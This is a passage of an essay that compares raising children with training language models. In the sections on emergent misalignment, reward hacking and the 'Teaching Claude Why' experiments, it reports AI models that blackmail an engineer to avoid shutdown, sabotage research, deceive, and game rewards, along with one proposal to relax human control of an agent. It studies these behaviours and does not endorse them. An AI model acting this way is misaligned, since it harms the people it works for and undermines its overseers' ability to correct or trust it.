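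Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four models with published weights. Training on misconduct strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Directly strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and directly changing features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal.

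They also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. But relevant subject matter was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the replies, or wording typical of a language model, was also important, and that doesn't obviously follow from the character account.

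Evans compares changing features directly to turning a knob, and warns that turning it too far produces gibberish. Even a moderate turn may produce behaviour that the model would never show by itself. Such experiments show that these features can cause misconduct, but not that every case of misconduct depends on them.

### One child, many characters

A child has one continuing life, and other people remember what she did yesterday. The children in Zhao's experiments therefore had a reputation to keep up when the researcher came back. GPT-4o had no such reputation to protect when it answered the eight questions, so pressure to live up to expectations can't explain its answers. A better comparison than the child might be an actor who gets a few pages of a script and works out what sort of person he is playing.

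A model can also switch personalities in ways that would be bizarre in a person. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. As Evans points out, such a model has two personalities under the same name, whereas people usually have one. GPT-4o also misbehaved more often when it had to reply in a format used for code, though nobody would expect a child's honesty to depend on the format of the answer.

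The change is also easier to reverse than a boy's reputation as a thief among his classmates. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of further training on good examples greatly reduced the misconduct, even when the examples came from a different subject. However, the recipe experiment is a reason to check whether the model has really changed or only behaves better in the situations people test.

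Some traits spread in ways that have no human counterpart. Evans's team gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, whereas a child wouldn't start to love owls by copying out an owl-loving friend's number puzzles. The preference spread much more effectively if both models came from the same original model, which suggests the numbers didn't carry a meaning any reader could have picked up.

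The comparison with a child is useful for considering what an act implies about the person doing it, but it is misleading about how stable a model's character will be. A few hundred training examples can be enough to replace a model's good character, whereas a well-brought-up child mostly keeps theirs.

### Is the character all there is?

If bad behaviour spreads, good behaviour might too, and Evans expects that it can. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, treats this as mildly good news. But the site's page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* objects that playing a good character doesn't show what drives the system. ChatGPT can explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. On this view, the character is a mask, and we need to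 know what determines which mask the system wears. The page also doubts that a model's internal idea of goodness is accurate enough for a far more capable system to pursue safely.

One reply is that there may be no hidden agent behind the character a model plays. Marks and colleagues describe this possibility in *The persona selection model*, without claiming to have shown that it is true. On this view, the underlying network only simulates what the Assistant would probably do, rather than using the Assistant for its own ends. Evans's current guess is that models have little agency outside their characters. He doesn't think deception by a model is evidence of a hidden agent, because characters can deceive too, just as a job applicant may pretend to be excited about a company without having a second self.

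But Evans makes an exception for reward hacking. There is evidence that some models are motivated to get a high score, and he thinks this might be "a bit of the agency" that lies outside the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that this uncertainty matters in practice, because the effect of several common safety methods depends on how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

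The reply is reasonable for today's models, but it rests on how they have behaved so far, and the objection is mainly about more capable ones. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to investigate this. When the model had permission to cheat, it cheated without becoming malicious. It may have been playing a decent character who knew that cheating was allowed, or training may have strengthened a pull towards reward that doesn't belong to any character. Developers could test these explanations by withdrawing the permission and clearly forbidding cheating on new tasks. The model should then stop cheating if it was playing a decent character, but continue wherever cheating is still rewarded if the pull towards reward was the cause.

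## What children bring to learning that models lack

An upbringing only works on a learner that responds to it, and children respond in ways that nobody had to teach them. Most children become decent adults if their parents are kind and occasionally strict. Some people therefore hope to give an AI system a good character from the start by bringing it up well, but this depends on the system responding as children do.

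### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a science-fiction show that someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They remove a lever from its bridge and take it to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled is still on the alien ship.

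Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake because they notice what changes, such as a lever moving, and overlook the machinery behind it, which is hidden and always present. Some AI programs, for example, stored statements such as "apple is a fruit", but they had only the word "apple", without the meaning it has for a reader who has held, cut and eaten apples.

He then gives the example of an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs more genetic machinery than an animal that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who moves the animal somewhere cold and sees the coat appear may think the cold alone caused it and overlook the role of the genes.

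On this account, loving parents are like the cold weather in that they trigger a response that evolution has already prepared. Children have evolved to return kindness for kindness and to test how much they can get away with. A lizard would learn very little at college because it lacks the evolved abilities that let humans learn there. Children also do more than copy what surrounds them. Yudkowsky's example is creole languages, which develop when children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages turn it into a language with a full grammar. He also mentions the Soviet Union, where posters and indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood has that effect on humans.

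He concludes that a program built only to maximise the number of paperclips would still do so after growing up in a loving family. Its designers would have to build in the response to loving parents. He thinks this would be harder than building in kindness directly, just as an animal's coat that changes with the weather takes more machinery than a permanent one.

The argument is strong against anyone who proposes to raise an AI without saying how it learns. The comparison with the coat is weaker if the machinery can itself be learned, because a system that learns from examples may pick up a conditional response without anyone designing it, even though such a response is harder to build by hand.

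### Drives that children are born with

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the objection more specific by asking what turns a child's experiences into lessons. Events in a family home become training data only when something determines which of them count as rewards or errors. In a child, the brain does this. Most children play with others because they want to, but some who grow up in similar homes have much less interest in it.

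Byrnes thinks one of the most important of these drives is a wish for approval, which makes it rewarding when people we care about think well of us, or even when we imagine they would. Tom Griffiths's daughter responded to his praise for sweeping because she already enjoyed praise, whereas a reinforcement learner responds only to a number.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a chess program controls a robot that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It lives in the same home as the children but learns only about chess. Byrnes also imagines a system that learns to predict what a video camera in the home will record next. When the mother begins "How are", the system finishes her sentence instead of answering her. It says "I'm hungry" at moments when people usually say it. Even if engineers gave the system a hunger signal of its own,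 it would learn to ignore the signal because it wouldn't help predict the video.

Someone who disagreed with Byrnes suggested that a designer could supply the missing motivation with little intervention. Several language models could depend on one another for information, in a kind of kindergarten, and the others would stop communicating with any that were dishonest. Byrnes replied that these models, unlike any child, would already have trained on text from the internet. They sound human because they have imitated human writing, whereas a child would sound human even if she had only ever met her mother.

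### What twins and adopted children show

Parents may have less influence on adult personality than plans for raising an AI assume. Researchers estimate this influence by comparing identical twins, who have almost exactly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, genes account for a share A of the differences between people in some trait, and the home that twins have in common accounts for a share C. The correlations between twins should then be:

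identical twins = A + C

fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Suppose identical twins have a correlation of 0.46 and fraternal twins 0.23. Then A is 0.46 and C is zero. The other 54% of the differences come from experiences the twins don't share, from chance and from errors in measurement.

Estimates for adult personality are often close to this. In a 1990 study by Thomas Bouchard and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, identical twins raised together had an average correlation of 0.49 across the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Those raised apart had an average of 0.50, although the second group had only 44 pairs. Adopted siblings, who share a home but not their genes, are usually hardly more alike in personality than strangers.

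The influence of genes is less certain than these figures suggest. In 2015, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko combined many studies and estimated that genes account for 40% of the differences in personality. Twin studies alone gave 47%, while family and adoption studies gave 22%. People may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make twin studies overstate the influence of genes. Some genes may also act only in particular combinations, which identical twins share but parents and children usually don't.

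None of this shows that parents don't matter. The share C includes only influences that make children from the same home more alike. If a strict father makes one daughter careful and the other defiant, C doesn't include his effect. Adoption agencies also screen families, so few of the children in these studies were adopted into violent or neglectful homes. And children learn much that a personality questionnaire doesn't measure, such as the language an adopted child learns from the family that raises her.

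Twin studies cast doubt on the idea that somewhat kinder parents reliably produce kinder adults. They can't test Yudkowsky's main claim, because they explain why people differ and his claim is about what nearly all children share. To test it, we would need a learner without a child's inborn drives.

### What a pretrained model already contains

Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code for an AI that would come to hate them and plot a rebellion if it felt deprived. Nobody has written such code, but language models can act out something similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

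The researchers now think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

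The comparison to a detached lever no longer fits language models well, because pretraining has given them detailed knowledge of how people respond to kindness, blame and disappointment, which they can use when someone speaks to them. Anthropic says such models seem to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to instil this. Claude once told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which fits the view that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining.

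But this knowledge only partly replaces an inborn drive. A pretrained model can continue a story about a boy who steals somebody else's lunch just as well as one about a boy who shares his own. A child knows about both kinds of boy too, but her wish for approval usually pushes her towards sharing. Developers have to give a model that push in post-training.

Creoles suggest another difference. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages add grammar that wasn't there, although linguists disagree about how much of that grammar is inborn. A model trained on the same mixture would learn to reproduce it, because adding grammar would make its predictions worse.

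A recent experiment partly supports Yudkowsky. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on. As Yudkowsky would expect, the same lesson had different effects because the learners were different. However, the developers created that difference by training on more text and didn't have to build the machinery by hand.

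### Two proposals to raise a model

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that developers now give a model its abilities first and add values afterwards, so the values are superficial and users can easily get around them. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns abilities and values together.

The rewritten text would have a single narrator. The model would train on someone saying that they are reading *Moby Dick* today, followed by the novel, instead of on the bare text. The narrator would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, and would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative. The material would move from simple ideas to difficult ones and reflect the chosen values from the start. Existing language models would do the rewriting, since there is far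 too much text for people to do it.

Aydin and colleagues offer these as ideas to explore and report no experiment. They acknowledge that someone has to choose the values, and that customers may prefer a neutral model they can adapt. They also say we shouldn't rely too much on intuitions about children, but point out that humans are our only example of aligning a generally intelligent organism.

The simplest version of the plan, in which every text begins with someone sitting down to read, may not do much, because the opening gives no clue to what comes next and the model can predict the rest without using it. A richer version, in which the narrator reacts to what happens, is more promising because the model has to learn what this person admires and regrets to predict those reactions. But the model still learns by predicting text, including what a loving grandson would say, whereas a real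 grandson listens partly because he loves his grandfather and wants to please him.

Mossakowski and Grass propose gradually reducing human control over a developing AI. They draw on the writer Alfie Kohn's idea of parenting that supports a child's autonomy. Parents give strong guidance at first, then hand over decisions step by step, settle disagreements by discussion, and aim for values the child holds as her own. Mossakowski and Grass accept that much of children's structure is innate, and suggest that a model's design and pretraining play a somewhat similar role.

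They would include the AI's own preferences in the training reward. People and the AI would negotiate its written principles, and developers would discuss updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. The AI would keep its memories from one version to the next unless there was a safety reason not to. They predict that AI systems raised this way would be more stable, less prone to reward hacking and deception, and better at handling situations their rules don't cover.

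Nobody has trained a model this way. The one practical example offered is Cade, a system of four cooperating agents that its operator built on Claude. At first the operator had to approve everything Cade did outside the system. Over about three months, the two negotiated more freedom for Cade, until it could send emails without approval. Cade also kept a log of occasions when its trained habit of complying conflicted with positions it had stated earlier. It failed to notice six of these at the time and resisted one. This shows that an operator can gradually relax the rules for an agent. But there was no similar system under fixed rules to compare it with, and most of the evidence is Cade's description of itself.

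Including the AI's preferences in the reward also creates a problem that parents don't have, since they can't rewrite a child's wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose a model prefers interesting tasks and earns extra reward when its preferences are met. Training could raise the reward by finding it more interesting tasks, or by changing the model so that it says it prefers whatever it already has.

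### Explaining a rule to a child

Parents are often advised to give reasons for a rule instead of only punishing a child who breaks it, and this advice is specific enough to test on a language model. From the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three kinds of discipline. One relies on power, such as threats and punishment, another withdraws affection, and the third, which he called "induction", explains how the child's act affects someone else. He thought induction drew the child's attention to the other person's distress, while punishment made the child think about what would happen to herself.

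Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that an explanation isn't always enough, because the child has to understand the parent's message correctly and also accept it. Acceptance depends partly on whether the message seems fair and whether the child gets on with the parent. A girl may be able to recite why she mustn't read her sister's diary and still think the rule is silly.

Much of the evidence that explanations work better is correlational. Parents who explain more tend to have children with stronger moral standards, but it is easier to reason with a calm child than a screaming one. Patient parents may also pass on genes that make their children patient.

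In 1969, Ross Parke studied young boys who heard an unpleasant noise when they reached for certain attractive toys. Some of the boys also heard a reason for leaving the toys alone, and they touched the toys less once the adult had gone. The experiment shows that reasons can help, but it measured only a few minutes of restraint and didn't test whether the boys had adopted a lasting norm.

### Teaching Claude why

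Kutasov and colleagues carried out the nearest equivalent with a language model. They started from Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional test, designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing similar temptations and never giving in, which had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception. They left this instruction out of the training data but kept the resulting answers, in which the AI was more likely to discuss its values before refusing.

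Another set of examples contained no temptation for the AI. In each, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something reasonable, and asked for advice. The AI gave a thoughtful answer that fitted Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have and explains why. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
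|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check for misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included temptations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

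Written descriptions of good character also helped. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the tests. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described what the AI was thinking as it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. The researchers don't know whether describing the AI's thoughts was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

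### Were the reasons responsible?

These results resemble the advice to parents, but the experiment didn't compare reasons with punishment. Every row of the table after the first comes from supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, which involves no punishment. The equivalent comparison in parenting would be between a father who silently sets a good example and one who explains what he is doing.

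Reasons may not have been the only thing that improved, either. Claude revised drafts of the example advice to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The drafts also responded to ethical dilemmas and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. Much of the difference must have come from the quality of the advice, or how well it fitted a single set of values.

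The model also differed from a child who is told off, because the child hears the reason from her mother, while fine-tuning taught the model to give reasons itself. A closer comparison might be a boy whose teacher asks him to advise a younger pupil who has been tempted to cheat. He has to work out what is wrong with cheating, and may then find it harder to cheat himself. The documents about the constitution are more like the mother's explanation, because they describe Claude's values from the outside.

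With those documents, the researchers found that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. It resembles Grusec and Goodnow's distinction between understanding a message and accepting it, but a child may reject a message because she finds it unfair, whereas the researchers suggest that the model has not fully taken on the character of Claude.

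Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov's team, who also found that the most obvious training generalised badly, and that some kinds of text did much better than others. But their experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models and a limited set of tests, so Lindsey's warning is a good reason not to assume that the improvement extends to every situation or to more capable models.

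### Similar results from different processes

Reasons could help both a child and a model, even if they work differently in each, because a reason contains information that a bare rule lacks. Suppose a father tells his son not to touch a vase. The boy may leave the vase alone but pick up a wine glass. If the father adds that the vase breaks easily, the boy can infer that he shouldn't touch the glass either. Any learner that can use this information should do better in new situations, whether it learns through empathy or by adjusting weights to predict text.

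For a language model, a stated reason may also indicate what sort of character is speaking. An AI that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might be honest, or it might not have noticed the chance. An explanation of why blackmail would be wrong is clearer evidence of honesty. If training on reasons works by making an honest character more likely, the training doesn't need to produce anything like guilt or a wish to please.

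Developers could test whether a model learns from the reasons in its training examples by changing the reasons while keeping the good behaviour the same. They could train one copy of the model on sound reasons and another on reasons that are equally long and well written but irrelevant, for example that blackmail is wrong because it takes too much time. If both copies behaved equally well in new situations, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement. If the second copy resorted to blackmail whenever it was quick, the model would have learned from the reasons. Developers would still know only what the model had learned to take into account, because a child and a model could both pass the test without sharing a motive.

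Putting good behaviour in conflict with reward would come closer to testing whether a model has something that acts like an inborn drive. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking if later training encouraged it. A girl who has learned to be honest may also cheat when she gains from it, but she still wants her parents to think well of her, which gives her a reason not to cheat every time. In a model's reinforcement learning, nothing discourages successful cheating unless developers have included a penalty for it in the reward.

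## The order and timing of learning in children and in networks

A parent whose four-year-old cheats at cards can reasonably expect the child to grow out of it, because many other children have passed through similar stages at similar ages. People sometimes predict that an AI system will also grow out of its faults because it is at an early stage. A model has no such timetable, so this prediction needs other support. It would be sound if we had reason to think that further training will remove the fault, as we do for some simple networks.

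### Broad distinctions first

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Their understanding can also stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that a very simple network does both.

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights, and training adjusts both slightly after each example to reduce the error. The researchers broke the training data down into distinctions, each with a strength s that measures how much of the data it explains. In a set containing a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the canary and the salmon, because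 it helps predict the properties of all four.

Let a be the amount of a distinction that the network has learned so far, which rises from near zero to s:

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)/τ

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Learning is slow at first because a signal has to pass through both layers, and neither can improve much while the other lets almost nothing through. It speeds up as a grows, then slows down again as a approaches s. A distinction that starts at a₀ is half learned at time

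t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.01, the network half learns a distinction of strength 4 after 0.75τ and one of strength 1 after 2.3τ. When it has learned 90% of the stronger distinction, it has learned 7% of the weaker one. A single-layer network would half learn both after about 0.7τ, so the order comes from having two layers.

How sudden a step looks depends on the network's starting value, a₀. For any small a₀, the network takes 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% of the weaker distinction. Reaching 10% takes 1.2τ if a₀ is 0.01, but 5.8τ if a₀ is one in a million.

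The equations assume that the weights start small and random and that each example changes them very little. They also assume a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. The broad-to-fine order also depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues describe data in which the finer categories are stronger, so the network learns those first. Their solution doesn't hold for a network that already has substantial knowledge, as a language model does when it enters post-training, so we can't use these equations to predict what the model will learn next.

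### An error that passes

For a while, the simple network distinguishes animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon. During this time, it predicts more and more strongly that salmon can fly. The prediction then weakens as the network learns the finer distinction. Children also come to believe things that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones.

The network grows out of this error with more training on the same data, because those data contain the correction. Someone who saw only the first half of training might wrongly conclude that it was making the network worse.

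But more training can't teach a network a distinction that the data barely contain. Saxe and colleagues calculated how large a category has to be for their network to pick it out from random noise. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a certain level of noise, a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties is large enough, but one of 30 items and 30 properties is too small for the network ever to learn from those data.

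### "Goed" and "went"

A child who has been saying "went" goes through a period of sometimes saying "goed", because she has learned to add "-ed" for the past tense and applies the rule to an irregular verb. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, looked for such errors in 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from the speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%. The errors began after a long period of correct use and continued at a low rate into the school years. Children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used often.

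Marcus and colleagues concluded that children remember irregular forms individually and fall back on the "-ed" rule when memory fails. On this account, a child who says "goed" has made progress, and she will stop making the error as she hears "went" more often, even if nobody corrects her.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland had started a dispute about such errors in 1986. They trained a network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network stored what it learned only in the strengths of its connections, with no separate rule or list of exceptions. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. After the change, it began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it recovered with further training.

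In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the researchers had caused the network's errors themselves by suddenly adding hundreds of verbs to its training. Marcus's team later found that children's errors didn't follow increases in the number or share of regular verbs they heard or used. The network's errors rose and fell much as a child's do, but perhaps for a different reason, which no one could have detected from the two curves alone.

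### Errors that stay

The best direct evidence on whether language models correct early mistakes as training continues comes from *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026). The researchers trained a small model on 100 million words and repeatedly tested it on 67 categories of English grammar. Each test compared a grammatical sentence, such as "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?", with a similar ungrammatical one, such as "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" The researchers recorded which sentence the model gave the higher probability, then compared results from the first 30% of its saved versions with results from the last 30%.

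| Early preference | Late preference | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

The model started out wrong in 33 categories and became right in only nine of them. Its preferences had mostly settled after about a fifth of the training.

Manna and colleagues suspect that in some categories the model relied on how often one word follows another. "What is" and "What has" are much more common than "What" followed by a noun, and in one category this favours the ungrammatical sentences. More text of the same kind contains the same common pairs, so training on it can sustain the error. By contrast, a child who says "goed" hears more examples of "went" in further ordinary speech, which can help correct the mistake.

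Some of the 24 failures may be due to flaws in the test. The researchers found supposedly ungrammatical sentences that are acceptable on another reading, and grammatical ones that make little sense. GPT-2, an older model trained on more text, scored higher overall. A different model may therefore avoid some of these errors, but that is no reason to expect this one to correct them with time.

### Comparing the order of learning

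The 100 million words in that experiment are roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). Large models train on far more. OLMo3, whose developers have published saved versions from different points in its training, learned from 5.9 trillion tokens. Even if each token counts as only half a word, that is nearly 30,000 times what the child hears by that age.

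In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used saved versions of OLMo3 and an older model family, Pythia, to find out what the models learned first. To test word forms, they compared the probabilities a model gave to forms such as "books" and "book" after "I love". Pythia began to favour the right forms by about 100 million training tokens, and this preference levelled off between one and ten billion. For meaning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of a word matched its final one. These representations didn't settle until after 100 billion tokens.

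The models acquired word forms long before their representations of meaning became stable, whereas children typically use many words meaningfully before they master word endings. A direct comparison is risky because a representation can be useful long before it stops changing, and the study included no children. The difference in how much language children and models receive is easier to interpret. Four-year-olds can already form the plural "wugs" for an invented creature called a "wug", although they have heard only a fraction of the 100 million words used to train the models.

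Other researchers emphasise the similarities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that models' internal representations develop in an order like that of the growing brain, from features found in children to features found only in adults. The review suggests that the structure of language may lead very different learners to develop in similar ways. It also reports that language models use more complex language when asked to speak as an older child. This is weaker evidence of similar development, because a finished model can imitate a two-year-old without having gone through a similar stage itself.

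Two problems make such comparisons hard to interpret:

- The curves may measure different things. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025), a child's curve shows the share of children who have said a word, while a model's curve comes from its predictions about where the word belongs. A child can understand a word for months before she says it.
- The order may come from the data. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns that a model's apparent stages may reflect the order in which it received its training text. If developers put simple stories before scientific articles, the model will learn simple words first whatever its design.

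Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match in behaviour isn't enough to show that a model learns as people do. They recommend comparing several models that differ in design or training to find which features the match requires. To test a claim about stages, researchers could shuffle the training text and retrain the model. If the stages disappear, they came from the order of the text.

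### Learning by talking to someone

A child also talks to people while she is learning language, and she can see from their reactions whether they understood. A language model gets no such feedback during pretraining on a fixed text. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what this feedback contributes.

Researchers trained a very small model on about 725,000 words that parents had spoken to infants up to a year old. The model then held 25-turn conversations with Google's Gemini, which played the parent. Gemini rated how easy each of the small model's remarks was to understand, from 0 to 100, and these ratings served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

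The small model became easier to understand and sounded more like real children, but it didn't consistently improve on tests of grammar and meaning. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for using language than for learning its structure. The experiment supports this only tentatively, because Gemini supplied both the rewards and the main measure of success. The "parent" in the experiment also couldn't act on the child's requests, such as by handing over a toy.

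### Is there an age when it is too late?

People who start a second language late generally learn its grammar less well than those who start early. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language entirely, but young children can. Researchers in France tested people born in Korea and adopted by French families as children, and found that they no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for eight years. These effects suggest a critical period, a stage of life when the brain is especially open to language. Some researchers think an inborn programme ends this period, while others think learning the first language is enough to make the brain less flexible.

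*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation on models that have no inborn programme of maturing. Some copies learned German or Finnish first and English afterwards. Others alternated between English and the other language from the start. Each copy trained on 600 million tokens of each language six times.

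The late starters did as well in English as the copies that alternated between languages, or better. They should have done worse if learning alone closed the critical period. They also quickly lost their first language when its text stopped, and training on each language's text 48 times instead of six didn't prevent the loss.

The researchers then made the models less flexible on purpose. When the second language began, they added a penalty to the training:

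penalty = λ × sum over all weights of (importance × change²)

The importance of a weight is an estimate of how much the first language depended on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With the penalty added, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second one less well, as people do. The results refute the claim that every successful learner must have a critical period, but they don't prove that the human one is inborn.

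Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, later applied a similar penalty to a much smaller network and found almost no effect on how the network represented sentences. They trained each version only once, on about 2,500 sentences per language, and didn't vary when the second language began. Their result is weak evidence about critical periods, but it suggests that adding such a penalty doesn't automatically make a network learn like a human.

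These results suggest that later training can change a model a great deal. Developers may therefore still be able to correct a fault they find late, but later training may also undo a good lesson the model learned early.

### Growing less like people

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes models behave less like human adults, the opposite of what we might expect if it were a kind of growing up. They collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. The researchers gave models the written record of a session and measured how much probability the models assigned to what the person did.

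Models that had only been pretrained almost always predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The researchers measured the gap as an effect size, which is the average difference divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. It has grown in newer models, rising across four generations of the Qwen family from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, while the pretrained versions kept getting better at predicting people.

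One likely reason is that post-training rewards correct and useful answers, whereas people make systematic mistakes. The gap was largest for experiments on reasoning and language. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference, even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age. So a model that can talk like a seven-year-old may be no better at predicting what a particular seven-year-old will do.

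The gaps are small, and Binz and colleagues compared finished models with people without looking at the order in which the models learned. They also found an exception in Centaur, a model trained further on human responses from such experiments, which became better at predicting people in new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28. Unlike a child, who grows into a human adult under almost any upbringing, a model has no adult form of its own. Post-training can make it more or less like people, depending on what its developers train it to do.

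### Predicting from the whole training history

If we can't predict a model's behaviour from its stage of development, we might try to predict it from its training. Brown and Young (2026) did this with simple agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a blue diamond. Many agents then trained with a different object. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, and many of the objects were new to the agent.

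The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. An agent that preferred diamonds to rings and rings to crosses, for example, usually preferred diamonds to crosses too. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the second object's new feature grew less than it otherwise would have.

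Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences. An agent's network has 4.8 million weights, but the method describes the agent with ten numbers, from which it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. The method then simulates the agent's training, one stage at a time, by adjusting the ten numbers to increase the reward the agent would earn.

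In a simplified example, all features start at zero and matter equally, and training continues until the rewarded object has a value of 2. An agent that trains on a blue diamond ends up with 1 for blue and 1 for diamond. It then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 1 because of its shape. The red diamond needs only 1 more to reach 2, so red and diamond gain 0.5 each. The second stage leaves the value of blue at 1.

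| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the agent in the second row now has to choose between a blue ring and a red ring. If rings have no value for it, the method gives it a 51% chance of going to the blue ring, a 31% chance of going to the red one, and an 18% chance of going to neither. Someone who knew only about its latest training would have guessed red.

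This may also explain why the maze agents kept early preferences while the language models forgot their first language. Learning English required the language models to change weights they had used for German or Finnish, whereas an agent can learn to reach a red diamond without losing its preference for blue.

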